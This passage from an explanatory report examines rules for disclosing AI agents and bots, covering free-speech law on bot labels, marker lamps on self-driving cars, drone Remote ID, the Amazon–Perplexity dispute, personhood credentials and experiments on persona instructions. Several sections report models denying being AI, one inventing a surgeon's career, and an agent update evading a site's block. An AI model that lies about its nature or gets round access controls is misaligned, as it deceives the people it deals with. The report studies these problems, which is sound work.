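In the United States, a law that requires people to add a statement to their speech can violate the First Amendment. This concern may apply to bot labels because a person usually chose the bot's message or wrote its program. A label can also undermine some uses of bots. For example, a satirical account that imitates a pompous politician may be less funny if every reply begins with a notice that software wrote it.

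Anonymous speech raises a separate problem. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court ruled for Margaret McIntyre, whom Ohio had fined $100 for handing out unsigned leaflets opposing a school tax. A dissident who is afraid to speak openly might use a bot for similar reasons.

Labeling a bot does not reveal who runs it. The danger to anonymity comes mainly from enforcement, which could unmask people wrongly suspected of being bots. An early version of California's bot law would have required platforms to set up a system for reporting suspected bots. Legislators removed that requirement after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that people could use the system to silence human speakers or force them to identify themselves.

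Requiring an agent to name its principal threatens anonymity much more directly. A rule like paragraph 31 would make sense for an agent that negotiates a contract, since the other side needs to know whom it is dealing with. The same rule would resemble the Ohio law that the Court rejected in McIntyre's case if it applied to an agent that posts political opinions. The First Amendment does not bind the EU, but American lawmakers who copied paragraph 31 would have to confine it to commerce or expect a serious challenge.

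Supporters of disclosure reply that businesses already must disclose many things, from a food's ingredients to the cost of a loan. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require that disclosure. States may generally compel businesses to disclose uncontroversial facts if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome.

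"You are talking to an AI" is short and factual, and it should pass the test in most sales conversations. The Court applied the test more strictly in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), when it ruled against a California law that made unlicensed pregnancy centres state in their advertisements that they had no medical licence. The state had shown only a hypothetical problem, and the law could require a 29-word notice in as many as 13 languages. A state defending an AI label would have better evidence, because experiments show that people often mistake AI systems for humans, but it should still keep the label short.

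These precedents favour laws like Maine's, which apply only to trade with consumers and only where someone might be misled. California's 2018 law is more open to challenge where it covers messages about elections, because political speech receives the strongest protection. Its intent requirement helps, because it exempts satirists and dissidents who are not trying to deceive anyone about the content of their messages. A general duty to label political bots, with no intent requirement, would cover them too.

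A case from Mack's state may be the closest precedent. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Court struck down a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of past donations had reached the charities. It added that the state could still require fundraisers to disclose that they were professionals. A notice that a leasing agent is an AI seems much closer to the disclosure the Court was willing to allow.

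## Should robots and driverless vehicles carry a visible mark?

People in physical spaces depend on what they can see or hear, because a notice in words would often come too late. A cyclist at a junction has a second or two to judge an oncoming car and cannot ask it anything, whereas a tenant who suspects that software wrote an email can ask before replying. The cyclist also did not choose to deal with software, while someone who opens a chat window usually did.

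Road users also often use non-verbal signals to settle who goes first, for instance where a road narrows, as the German motoring club ADAC (2025) points out. In an automated car, everyone is a passenger, and what they do has no direct influence on the vehicle. A pedestrian might step into the road because the person in the driver's seat nodded, even though the nod is no sign that the car will stop.

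People may wrongly assume that a person is driving a driverless car. This is a different mistake from Laura Mack's, because nobody takes the car itself for a person.

### Robots with human or animal bodies

A robot could cause Mack's mistake if it looked enough like a human. The experiments on passing described earlier used text, recorded speech and video calls, so it is hard to judge from them how close humanoid robots are to this. AI agents were easy to recognise on video, and a robot in the same room would also need a convincing walk, hands and skin. It should therefore be harder to mistake for a person at close range, though this is an inference that the experiments did not test. Someone who sees a clothed robot from behind at dusk would have fewer cues.

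Under the European Commission's guidelines, whether a provider must disclose that a robot is an AI system depends on how obvious its artificial nature is. Article 50(1) of the AI Act covers physical interaction as well as conversation, so it can apply to humanoid robots, robots that work alongside people and robotic pets, but not to an assembly robot in a closed factory. Visible mechanical parts make a robot's artificial nature more obvious, and close imitation of a living thing makes it less so. In one of the Commission's examples, the provider of a robotic companion pet that looks very much like a real animal and behaves like one must disclose that it is an AI system. None of the Commission's examples of non-obvious interactions is a humanoid robot, so providers of humanoids have to apply the general test themselves.

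The provider of a robot used in public has to consider everyone likely to meet it, not just its buyer. If those people include children, elderly people or people with disabilities, the provider must expect the average person to notice less. The duty also applies to each person's first interaction, so a notice in the manual would not be enough, because passers-by will never see it. For a lifelike robot among strangers, a mark on the body seems the simplest way to comply, though the Commission does not prescribe one.

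A visible mark does not help people who cannot see it. The Commission recommends combining visual, written and spoken notices where appropriate. It thinks a distinctive tone could help people with impaired sight, but does not consider a tone alone sufficient.

Article 50(1) probably does not cover a driverless car that merely passes someone in the street, because it applies only to two-way exchanges. Regulators are dealing with cars separately.

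### Turquoise lamps on self-driving cars

A marker lamp for an automated driving system is an exterior light that comes on when software is driving. It is most useful on cars with systems like Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, because they look the same from outside whether the software or the person behind the wheel is driving. Drive Pilot drives only under limited conditions, and the person has to be ready to take over. An empty driver's seat makes it clearer that software is driving, but only to people close enough to see it.

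Walsh suggested a flashing magenta light in 2015, but the industry has favoured turquoise. Mercedes said in an announcement, which AutoUA reposted, that it uses turquoise because other road users can detect it quickly and reliably, and because it differs from the colours of traffic lights, emergency lights and existing vehicle lamps. The company's test cars have turquoise lamps at the front, at the rear and on both outside mirrors.

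So far, carmakers have needed separate permission from each state or country. Mercedes-Benz (2023) announced the first approvals, from California and Nevada, in December 2023. California's covered only freeway tests and was valid for two years, according to AutoVision News, so it would have expired at the end of 2025 unless the state renewed it. Nevada allowed the lamps on production cars from the 2026 model year. In April 2024, Fortune corrected an article by Jones (2024) to say that the lamps would go only on test cars for the time being. Germany gave its approval in March 2025, according to Mercedes-Benz (2025).

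A United Nations task force is working on an international regulation, but its drafts differ on whether cars must have the lamps. *ADS marker lamps* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) summarises a June 2026 draft that would make them mandatory at the front and rear. A September draft, also on GlobalAutoRegs, sets requirements for the lamps only if a vehicle has them, and tentatively allows countries to prohibit them.

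If turquoise lamps are optional, a pedestrian who sees one lit knows that software is driving, but she cannot assume that a car without one has a human driver.

#### What people want

China submitted a survey of 4,865 people in 26 provinces to the task force in November 2026. According to the summary by GlobalAutoRegs, 83.6% supported fitting the lamps to automated vehicles. Respondents preferred a dedicated lamp to other kinds of marking and prioritized visibility from behind. Only 26.1% would accept a higher price for the car, which is unsurprising because the people who benefit most from a lamp are outside the car.

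*ADS Marker Lamps*, a paper on Mercedes's field tests and customer studies, reports high interest and positive feedback. This is useful evidence that drivers would tolerate the lamps, but weaker evidence that the lamps help pedestrians.

At a UN meeting in October 2025, experts from France, Japan and an association of parts suppliers supported making the lamps visible from every side (session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *TF AVSR*, 2025). They wanted all road users, including pedestrians, to see the lamps, not only the police.

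### Would people bully a marked car?

Opponents of marking worry that it would help other drivers identify automated cars and take advantage of them. ADAC assumes that automated vehicles drive very defensively. A driver who recognises one could cut in front of it, confident that it will brake, and a pedestrian could step out for the same reason. The compliance paradox in the laws of war is similar, because an enemy can exploit a system that reliably shows restraint.

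The 2019 cooperation game gives this worry some support, since people cooperated less when they knew their partner was a bot. But players in that game risked only a lower payoff, while a driver who misjudges whether an automated car will brake could be injured.

Most respondents to the Chinese survey reported caution rather than aggression around automated vehicles. Among drivers, 64.0% agreed that they would change lanes to keep away from one, and 78.1% of cyclists agreed that they would slow down. Among pedestrians, 72.3% said they hesitated when they saw one. These answers are self-reported, and few people would admit to planning to act aggressively. Even if most people are cautious, a small number of aggressive drivers could be enough to make a journey slow and unpleasant.

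Caution can also cause problems. A driver who changes lanes to avoid a car with a turquoise lamp makes an extra manoeuvre, and a pedestrian who hesitates at a crossing may keep the car waiting.

When NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, commissioned research on how other drivers behave towards self-driving vehicles, it said the effects of identifying a vehicle as self-driving were unknown. The most convincing test would use the same cars on the same roads, with the lamps that identify them as self-driving switched on for some journeys and off for others, and count how often other drivers cut in. It should also record whether pedestrians make fewer mistakes about who is driving when the lamps are on, so that this benefit can be weighed against any bullying by other drivers.

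Even if some road users do bully marked cars, leaving the cars unmarked would not fully prevent it. People can see that nobody is in the driver's seat, and regular commuters may learn to spot a cautious driving style. Traffic law can also punish drivers who cut in. The risk of bullying justifies careful trials, but on this evidence it is not a strong enough reason to keep pedestrians from knowing whether a car is driving itself.

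### Drones and the digital licence plate

People can see a drone but usually not the person responsible for it. The United States has tried to solve this with Remote ID, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls a "digital license plate". The British robotics principles had suggested something similar for robots. Remote ID makes a drone traceable but does not reveal whether a person or software is steering it. A marker lamp shows that software is driving but not who is responsible for it.

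Most drones that owners must register also need Remote ID. According to ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis (A11L.UAS.91)* (2025), an FAA-funded study, these drones broadcast an identification number, their position, altitude and speed, and the time, at least once a second. A drone with built-in Remote ID also broadcasts the location of its control station, which is normally where the pilot is. Owners of older drones can add a module that broadcasts the take-off point instead. Drones without either may fly only in areas the FAA has approved for flights without Remote ID.

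The signal travels by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, so people nearby can pick it up on a compatible phone. Only the FAA can match the number to an owner, and it can share the result with authorised police and security officials. A neighbour could find out where the pilot is standing but not the pilot's name. Withholding the name gives pilots some privacy, but they may still worry that an angry neighbour will confront them.

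#### Could the police use it?

GAO's *Drones* (2024), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, found that state, local and tribal police knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in investigations. An officer who had detected a drone's number had to ask an FAA agent for the owner's details. The FAA had 25 such agents nationwide, and they also worked on cases such as drug smuggling. They typically replied within 48 hours, long after most drones would have landed. All seven police agencies that GAO asked about this said they needed the information in real time.

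By January 2026, according to GAO's updates, the FAA had built a system that lets authorised users look up a drone's registration. That March, it showed police at a conference how to use an app that displays registration data for drones flying nearby. But the Department of Homeland Security's own app, which it had expected to finish by August 2025, was still outstanding. The Justice Department chose not to take part and has no direct access to the data. More than two years after the rule began to apply to drone operators, many of the people meant to read the mark were only starting to learn how.

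#### How many drones carry it?

In April 2025, about 50% of American commercial drone registrations and 31% of recreational ones listed Remote ID equipment, according to FAA figures in the ASSURE study. *Three Take-Aways from the FAA’s Assure A50 sUAS Traffic Analysis Study* (McNabb, 2025) describes these as the shares of drones "actually broadcasting", but they come from registration records, not observed flights. The figures also do not measure how many people break the rule, because an owner may have registered a drone that no longer flies, or may fly only in an approved area.

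Sensors cannot fill this gap. A follow-up study with sensors at 64 locations found that DJI, a Chinese manufacturer, made more than 96% of the drones detected. DroneXL (2026) cautions that these data omit drones that do not broadcast. If an operator switches off Remote ID to avoid attention, the drone will not appear in the compliance statistics or on a police officer's phone.

Distance is another limit, because a broadcast leaves no record when no receiver is in range. McNabb reports that the sensors in the first study reliably picked up drones within a mile but almost never detected them beyond ten miles. The FAA originally proposed that drones also send their data over the internet, where people farther away could read it, but dropped this after public opposition and technical difficulties.

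### What a workable mark needs

#### Recognition at a distance

People must be able to read a mark from far enough away to have time to react. Making it brighter helps only up to a point. In *Indoor Evaluation Experiment on the Nighttime Perception of Automated Driving System Marker*, Abe, Kato and colleagues (2025) tested how the brightness and pulsing of a blue-green lamp on a car's front roof affected visibility, glare and annoyance. The June draft of the UN rules would allow front lamps of up to 300 candela by day but only 125 at night.

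Remote ID can be detected from farther away than a small lamp can be seen, but only by someone who has a receiver and thinks to use it. That may be enough for an investigator, but it doesn't help a pedestrian who has two seconds to decide.

#### A shared meaning

People need to know what the mark means without looking it up. Turquoise has an advantage over other colours because an American industry standard and a Chinese draft standard both used it by 2023, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AVSR task force demonstration of ADS marker lamps* (2023). If other countries chose it too, tourists would not have to learn a new colour in each one. A September 2026 proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would keep the lamp from flashing and turn it off on any side where the car is indicating, so that people don't confuse it with the indicator.

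Pavement robots might be able to use the same colour once people had learned what it means on cars. If each manufacturer designed its own badge instead, most passers-by would probably mistake the badges for logos.

#### Resistance to copying

The Chinese survey suggests a motive for human drivers to fake a marker lamp. If most drivers keep away from automated cars, a turquoise lamp could gain a driver some space in heavy traffic. It might also persuade a police officer that a driver looking at a phone is letting the software drive. Fake lamps would make real ones less credible, just as false red crosses weaken trust in the real emblem. China's submission therefore calls for enforcement against unauthorised lamps.

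The June draft would prohibit manual switching of the lamps, which would come on automatically and only when the car is fully in automated mode. This should prevent a driver from misusing a genuine lamp, but not from buying an imitation. Police could check a suspicious car against an electronic signal that is harder to forge. Pedestrians would still have to trust what they see, so the lamp's reliability would depend on penalties for fakes.

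Remote ID has a related weakness. An owner can move an add-on module from one drone to another, so the signal identifies the owner but not necessarily the aircraft.

#### No penalty for the bearer

Operators have less reason to avoid a mark if it does not leave them worse off. Broadcasting Remote ID makes drone pilots easier to catch, and they get nothing like a uniformed fighter's immunity in return. ASSURE's sensors recorded some flights above the 400-foot limit, all by drones that were broadcasting. A pilot who flew just as high without Remote ID would have left no such evidence.

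The cost of a mark can be a penalty too, but building the mark in at the factory spreads that cost across all buyers. Of the commercial drone registrations with Remote ID, 81% listed built-in equipment rather than an add-on module. Carmakers could also build in marker lamps. If every new car capable of driving itself had to have them, no manufacturer would lose sales to a cheaper, unmarked rival. As older cars left the roads, people could also be more confident that a car without a turquoise light had a human driver.

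## Who pays when AI agents hide among people online?

An AI agent can work through a real person's account, device or home connection, which makes it hard for a website to block the agent without also blocking the person.

When an agent shares a family's internet connection, a site may detect it but be unable to block it without also blocking the family. This problem is different from an agent passing as human. Once a site recognises a disguised agent on a company's server, it can block that agent without affecting anyone else.

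The parallel with human shielding has limits. Nobody is under attack, and a person caught by a filter usually loses time or access, not her life. Many people also agreed to let an agent act for them, such as a shopper who sends one to buy nappies, though others don't know that an agent is using their connection. Intent differs too. Article 51 of Additional Protocol I forbids using civilians to shield a military target, but a shopping agent may work inside a customer's account because the customer shops there.

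### Amazon and Perplexity

Perplexity's Comet browser includes an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon while its user is logged in. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the browser runs on the user's own computer and fetches Amazon's pages as any browser would. The Assistant sends screenshots of those pages to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions.

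Amazon says it told Perplexity that agents in its store must act transparently. According to Amazon's complaint, quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon set up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 to keep Perplexity's Comet agent out of customers' accounts, and Perplexity released an update that evaded the barrier within 24 hours. If true, this is better evidence of deliberate hiding than the agent's presence in an account alone.

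Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of configuring Comet not to identify its agent and arguing that trespass is unlawful even when it involves "code rather than a lockpick", as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Amazon also argued that agents inside password-protected accounts put customers at risk. In a later filing, summarised by MLex (2026), it said that website owners are best placed to guard against the "rogue actions" of agents and should set the terms on which agents enter.

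Perplexity replied that its users, not the company, were accessing Amazon's servers. It also accused Amazon of suppressing a competitor that threatened Amazon's advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Both companies claim to protect customers, and both have other interests. Amazon can reasonably worry that an agent will order the wrong thing from someone's account, but it also loses advertising revenue if software does the browsing.

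#### What the courts decided

On 9 March 2026, federal judge Maxine Chesney in California ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had collected there. The Ninth Circuit appeals court put the order on hold and then overturned it on 4 August.

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges held that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person", so it is the shopper who accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help. They were also concerned that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability, according to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). Civil liberties groups had warned in a brief that Amazon's reading of the law would discourage journalism and research that rely on automated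 tools, according to the Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* page (2026).

The court ruled only on the meaning of "access" in this case, and did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable for the Assistant's actions under other laws. In a footnote, the court left Amazon free to regulate its users' access through its terms of service.

That leaves the users at risk. In comments published with McCarthy's analysis, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could bring claims against them. Suing shoppers would be bad for business, but Amazon could close their accounts, and a customer might lose years of purchases over a dispute between two companies.

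#### Where the case stands

On 10 September, the appeals court declined to change its ruling (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that the complaint also accuses Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that was contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers. The August ruling depended on how Comet works, so evidence that the judges had misunderstood this could matter a great deal. As of late September, the contract claims were undecided.

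Amazon had started blocking another agent, Meta's Muse, the evening before. Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse cannot see people's passwords. Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a pop-up saying that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating the conditions they had accepted.

The pop-up suggests that a site can sometimes block an agent without shutting out its user. But the site must first recognise the agent, so an agent that hides makes the site more likely to restrict the whole account.

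### Household connections

A residential proxy network routes its customers' internet traffic through other people's home devices, so that requests appear to come from a household instead of a data centre. Some networks pay people to install an app that shares their connection. Others hide the sharing in free software. Businesses have lawful uses for these networks, such as checking which prices a shop shows in another country.

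The US Justice Department announced in May 2024 that it had dismantled the 911 S5 network, which spread through free VPN programs, a type of software meant to make browsing more private. The network covered more than 19 million internet addresses, about 614,000 of them in the United States, and criminals used it for fraud. An AI agent that needs to look like a person browsing from home could use the same kind of service, though this case did not involve AI agents.

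Hidden sharing is the online case closest to human shielding. The householder gains nothing from it and cannot object because she doesn't know about it. If a site blocks her IP address, her family may lose access too, and investigators who trace a fraud to that address will come to her first.

Arbel and colleagues imagine a man in 2030 who lets an AI agent improve his slow internet connection. Three months later, the FBI visits and tells him that his home network has been using nearby networks without permission, including a defence contractor's. Several companies' agents took part, some of them no longer exist, and nobody can say which one made the decision.

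The appeals court's view that the user does the accessing makes sense for someone who tells Comet to buy nappies. It doesn't fit this man well, because he asked only for faster internet. American hacking law requires intent, so he should have a defence, but he might need a lawyer to argue it.

### Lent and sold accounts

Some people lend or sell accounts that have already passed an identity check. They do this knowingly and usually profit, so they are less like human shields than like civilians who join the fighting. Such civilians lose their protection only while they take part. Similarly, a site could suspend a lent account until its owner regains control, instead of banning the owner for life.

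Someone who lends an account may not know what the borrower plans, either. A student who rents out her marketplace account might think she is helping a small trader, then find that an agent has posted hundreds of false reviews in her name. The site may respond by checking everyone's identity more often, including people who would never lend an account.

### What suspicion costs people

#### Time

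Sites often give visitors who look suspicious a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. In 2023, Andrew Searles and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, published a study in which 1,400 people solved 14,000 of these puzzles. People took about 9 to 15 seconds to solve the distorted-text puzzles and got them right between 50% and 84% of the time. Bots described in earlier research solved them in under a second and were almost always right.

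Searles and two colleagues later estimated that people had spent 819 million hours on Google's reCAPTCHA alone over 13 years. The estimate depends on assumptions about how many puzzles people solved, but even a tenth of that would be a lot of time to spend on a test that software can pass. The burden is also uneven, since a visual puzzle that delays most visitors by ten seconds can stop a blind visitor altogether.

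#### Wrongful blocks

Wrongful blocks are difficult to count, because a site that knew it had blocked a person would normally let them in. Cloudflare found indirect evidence of such blocks in 2025, when it studied internet addresses that many customers share because their provider does not have enough. Sites restricted traffic from these addresses about three times as often as other traffic, although the shared addresses' traffic was no more likely to come from bots. Sharing is especially common in developing countries, so people there are more likely to have their access restricted because of what a stranger on the same address did.

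Even a fairly accurate filter can block many people when most visitors are human. Suppose a site receives a million visits a day, 20,000 of them from agents it wants to keep out. If its filter blocks 90% of the agent visits and wrongly blocks 1% of the human visits, it stops 18,000 agent visits and 9,800 human visits a day. About 35% of the blocked visits are therefore human.

Now suppose the agents move to household connections and the filter catches only 45% of them. It still stops 9,800 people but only 9,000 agents, so most of the visitors it turns away are human. If the site makes the filter stricter to catch more agents, it will also stop more people. All these numbers are invented, but they show how operators who hide their agents can make access harder for other visitors.

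#### False accusations and doubt

People also mistake each other for machines, as participants often did in the listening tests and Turing tests described earlier. Those participants knew a machine might be present, so accusations should be rarer in ordinary conversation. But someone accused of being an AI has no good reply, because an agent could also write "I'm a real person".

The doubt can spread to recordings, as Müller and Choong's study suggested, and to news reports. Dishonest people can exploit it. In experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno found that politicians could win back support by falsely dismissing written reports of a scandal as misinformation. The tactic mostly failed when there was video. The experiments tested claims of misinformation in general, so they do not show how much of this doubt comes from AI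 agents.

### What does a site owe the people it blocks?

An army must still take care to spare civilians when its enemy uses them as shields. By the same reasoning, the people around an AI agent should not lose their claim to fair treatment because of its operator's misconduct.

The wartime duty to take precautions suggests that a site should try a narrow measure before a broad one. It could slow suspicious traffic, or ask the account holder to confirm a purchase, before closing an account. The duty to warn suggests telling people when a filter has stopped them, since many would otherwise assume the site was broken. Proportionality means comparing the harm an agent might do with the harm to the people the filter will catch. A ticket seller facing thousands of automated purchases has a better reason for strict checks than a newspaper that an agent occasionally reads.

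Sites, unlike armies, can also reverse a mistake. The EU's Digital Services Act requires many online platforms to give reasons when they suspend an account for breaking their terms, and to let the user complain. The platforms can't leave the decision on that complaint to software alone. These rules do little for a visitor whom a filter blocks before she has an account.

Site owners can object that a shop does not have an army's duties and has no general duty to admit everyone. A small publisher may not have the staff to hear appeals, and an operator could use a detailed explanation of a block to avoid the next one. These are good reasons to keep a site's duty to the people it blocks modest. A site can tell someone that it has blocked her without revealing how it decided, and the duty should be stronger where she has more to lose. Someone locked out of her email or a benefits office needs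 a quick human review, which matters less for a recipe site because she can use another one.

### Personhood credentials

Many sites ask for a phone number to limit how many accounts one person can open, but this check is cheap to defeat. Researchers at the University of Cambridge reported in December 2025 that phone verification for a fake account cost an average of about $0.26 in the United States and $4.93 in Japan.

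A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real person, ideally without revealing who. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and a large group of co-authors set out the idea in 2024. Suppose Ana wants to comment on a planned road on her council's website:

1. Ana visits an issuer, such as a government office, and proves that she is a real person, for instance by showing her passport. The issuer checks that it has not already given her a credential.
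2. The issuer signs a credential, and Ana's phone stores it with a secret key.
3. When the council's website asks for proof, her phone uses a zero-knowledge proof. This is a cryptographic method that shows she holds a valid credential without showing which one.
4. The phone combines her secret key with the website's name to create a pseudonym. The council sees the same pseudonym each time she returns, but other sites see different ones, so they cannot compare records to follow her.
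5. The council allows one account per pseudonym. If Ana breaks the rules, it can suspend that account without learning her name.

The main benefit is a limit on scale. An opponent of the road could still have software write his letter, but he couldn't send a hundred letters as a hundred different residents. The limit is looser if several issuers each give him a credential.

A credential does not show who is typing. Ana could give an agent access to hers, and the council would still see a valid proof. Credentials would not resolve Amazon's dispute with Perplexity either, because everyone agrees that real customers own the accounts that Comet uses.

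#### Privacy

The issuer knows who has enrolled, even if it cannot see where they use their credentials. Ana has to trust that the system works as designed because she cannot check it herself. Some systems identify people by their bodies, and a person whose iris scan leaks cannot replace it as she would a password. World, a company that scans irises to issue such credentials, has had trouble with regulators and courts. In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete the biometric data it had collected there.

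Cheap and easy proof of being human might also lead more sites to demand it. People who now read and write online without proving anything could then face a check on every site they visit, and a government that controlled the only issuer could silence a critic by refusing to renew her credential. Adler and his co-authors favour several issuers, partly to limit this power.

#### Exclusion

A system based on official documents leaves out people who have none. The World Bank estimated in 2023 that about 850 million people lacked official proof of identity. Others have no smartphone, share one with relatives, or avoid government offices because of their immigration status. Iris scans could help some people without papers, but they collect more sensitive data.

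#### Resale

People can sell credentials just as they sell accounts. Press reports in 2023 described a black market in China for World-verified accounts at around $30 each. At that price, a thousand identities would cost $30,000, which would deter a prankster but perhaps not a political campaign or a criminal group.

Someone who sells her credential for $30 may lose more than she gains. If each person can have only one, she may be unable to use any site that requires one, and any ban the buyer receives will apply to her. Issuers could make resale harder by having credentials expire often or by requiring a face scan at each use. But frequent renewal is a burden for people who live far from an issuer, and repeated scans take away much of the privacy that the cryptography was meant to provide.

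### Who has to prove what?

With personhood credentials, people have to prove they are human, and a site may treat anyone without a credential as a machine. This reverses the rule in war, where fighters must mark themselves and anyone whose status is in doubt is presumed to be a civilian.

A rule that agents must identify themselves, perhaps with an agent credential, works only on operators who obey it or fear getting caught. A site that checks for human credentials instead doesn't have to find the agents that hide. But this makes innocent people prove they are human, and those who have the most trouble getting a credential are often the people filters already disadvantage most.

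That burden is easier to justify where each person should get one share, as in a petition, a public consultation or a sale of scarce tickets. An operator posing as hundreds of people reduces everyone else's share. The burden is much harder to justify for reading the news or buying socks, where a second visit by the same person harms nobody. Even a council running a public consultation would need to offer another way to take part, such as a letter or a visit to its office, for people who can't get a credential or don't want one. It would have to pay staff to handle those responses.

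## Can a duty to disclose be enforced?

Few people who deal with an undisclosed AI agent know to complain, so enforcement of a disclosure duty can't rely on complaints alone. Developers can train models to answer honestly, websites can look for agents among their visitors, agents can carry credentials, and authorities can investigate operators.

### Will a model admit to being an AI?

Gausen and colleagues asked six models 20 versions of the question "Are you a human?": OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek's Chat V3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, Alibaba's Qwen3 Next 80B and Hume's EVI. They asked each version ten times under each of 35 sets of instructions, like those a business gives a model before a conversation starts, so each model gave 7,000 answers in text. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the researchers counted vague ones as failures.

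| Type of instructions | Example | How often models said they were AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain assistant | A helpful assistant | Almost always, except for Hume's EVI |
| Role-play | A 20-year-old woman called Jane | Less than half the time for most models |
| Strict role-play | Jane, who must not break character | Less often still |
| Concealment | Jane, who must not say she is an AI | Less than 1.5% of the time for every model |

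The role-play result matters most for ordinary businesses. A company may name its agent Jane and give it an age only to make it sound friendly, but the agent may then deny being an AI, as one model did in the tests when it claimed to be "just a regular guy".

The researchers also tried adding an instruction to always disclose when asked, but the model still did so less than 25% of the time when the rest of its instructions were to conceal what it was. GPT-4o disclosed that it was an AI more often when the question was spoken, while EVI showed no consistent difference. The tests were all in English, and each asked only one question, so a person who kept asking might get a different answer.

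#### Professional roles

People often ask about an adviser's qualifications without asking whether the adviser is human. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) tested how sixteen open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, respond in that situation. Four questions asked each model how it had acquired its knowledge, how it reasoned, what its limits were and why anyone should trust its reasoning, but none asked outright whether it was an AI.

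| Role in the instructions | Answers that acknowledged being an AI |
|---|---|
| AI assistant | 99.9% |
| No role | 99.8% |
| Financial adviser | 60.1% |
| Small business owner | 34.3% |
| Classical musician | 26.5% |
| Neurosurgeon | 24.0% |

When given the neurosurgeon role, models acknowledged being AI only 3.8% of the time on the first question. One model described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations, elaborating on a false biography in which a person had given it 25 years of experience. The average acknowledgement rate across the four professions ranged from 2.8% for one model to 74.2% for another, and was only weakly related to model size.

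Gausen and colleagues do not define a question about training as a question about identity, so these models could pass the minimum test of honesty and still leave a patient with a completely false idea of who was advising her. The European Commission's guidelines are stricter on this point because they expect disclosure whenever someone seems likely to be confused.

Diep also tried adding instructions to make the neurosurgeon persona more honest. Telling the model to prioritise honesty raised disclosure only from 22.7% to 26.2%. Telling it to answer honestly if asked about its "true nature" raised it to 66.6%, although the effect varied widely and a few models barely improved or got worse. A specific instruction can therefore help a business that has carelessly written a misleading role, but Gausen and colleagues' results suggest that it won't prevent deception by a business that also tells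 the model to lie.

#### What OpenAI and Anthropic say their models should do

Anthropic mostly wants its model, Claude, to use judgement instead of following fixed rules, according to *Claude's Constitution* (2026), but its rule on this question is firm. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by the blogger Mowshowitz, quotes an instruction to "never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know", even when Claude is playing another AI persona. A phone company could therefore call its Claude-based agent Emma, but the agent should not claim to be human to a customer who sincerely wants to know.

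The word "sincerely" allows fiction, much as Gausen and colleagues do by separating identity from role. A user who has set up a detective story and asks the detective whether he is human probably wants the story to continue. But the model has to guess whether a question is sincere, and a lonely user may begin with a story and later want a real answer. The word "user" also excludes some people who deal with an agent, such as a car dealer who receives emails from a buyer's AI agent. A broader ban on deceiving people, which Mowshowitz quotes alongside this rule, may cover him.

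The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules, includes the assistant's identity among the facts it can typically share with users (OpenAI, 2025). If someone asks about confidential instructions, the assistant should refuse to answer rather than lie. It may depart from the truth only as a last resort, for instance when this is strictly necessary to protect something a business has expressly marked as confidential. A business might try to stretch that exception to cover the fact that its agent is an AI, although by default the assistant can share its identity.

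Refusing to answer would also satisfy OpenAI's preference for silence over lying, but it would fail Gausen and colleagues' test, which requires a clear answer. Someone who asks "Are you a person?" and hears "I can't discuss that" may guess that they are talking to an AI, but a duty to disclose should not depend on people guessing.

In October 2026, OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, which organises the rules around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The change may make little practical difference, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the old and new versions similar in substance. OpenAI also concedes that its released models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*.

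These experiments are weak evidence of how well either company keeps to its rules. Neither included an Anthropic model. Gausen and colleagues tested one OpenAI model, GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and Diep tested only downloadable models. Repeating the 20 questions on current products would take little work, because Gausen and colleagues have made their test public.

#### Could developers make honesty harder to remove?

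Gausen and colleagues suggest enforcing disclosure with methods that developers already use to stop models from producing dangerous material. During training, developers could reward honest answers about identity and teach the model to refuse instructions to deny being an AI. They could also add a filter that recognises questions about identity and replaces evasive answers.

A simpler idea is a universal safe phrase, such as "AI alert", that would make any AI system disclose that it is an AI. Gausen and colleagues advise against it because people would have to know the phrase, it might not work in other languages, and anyone who wanted to disable it would know what to target.

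A business can still add a line of instructions that stops a model from saying it is an AI when asked, but a developer that runs its own model could eventually make this much harder.

### Can a website detect an agent?

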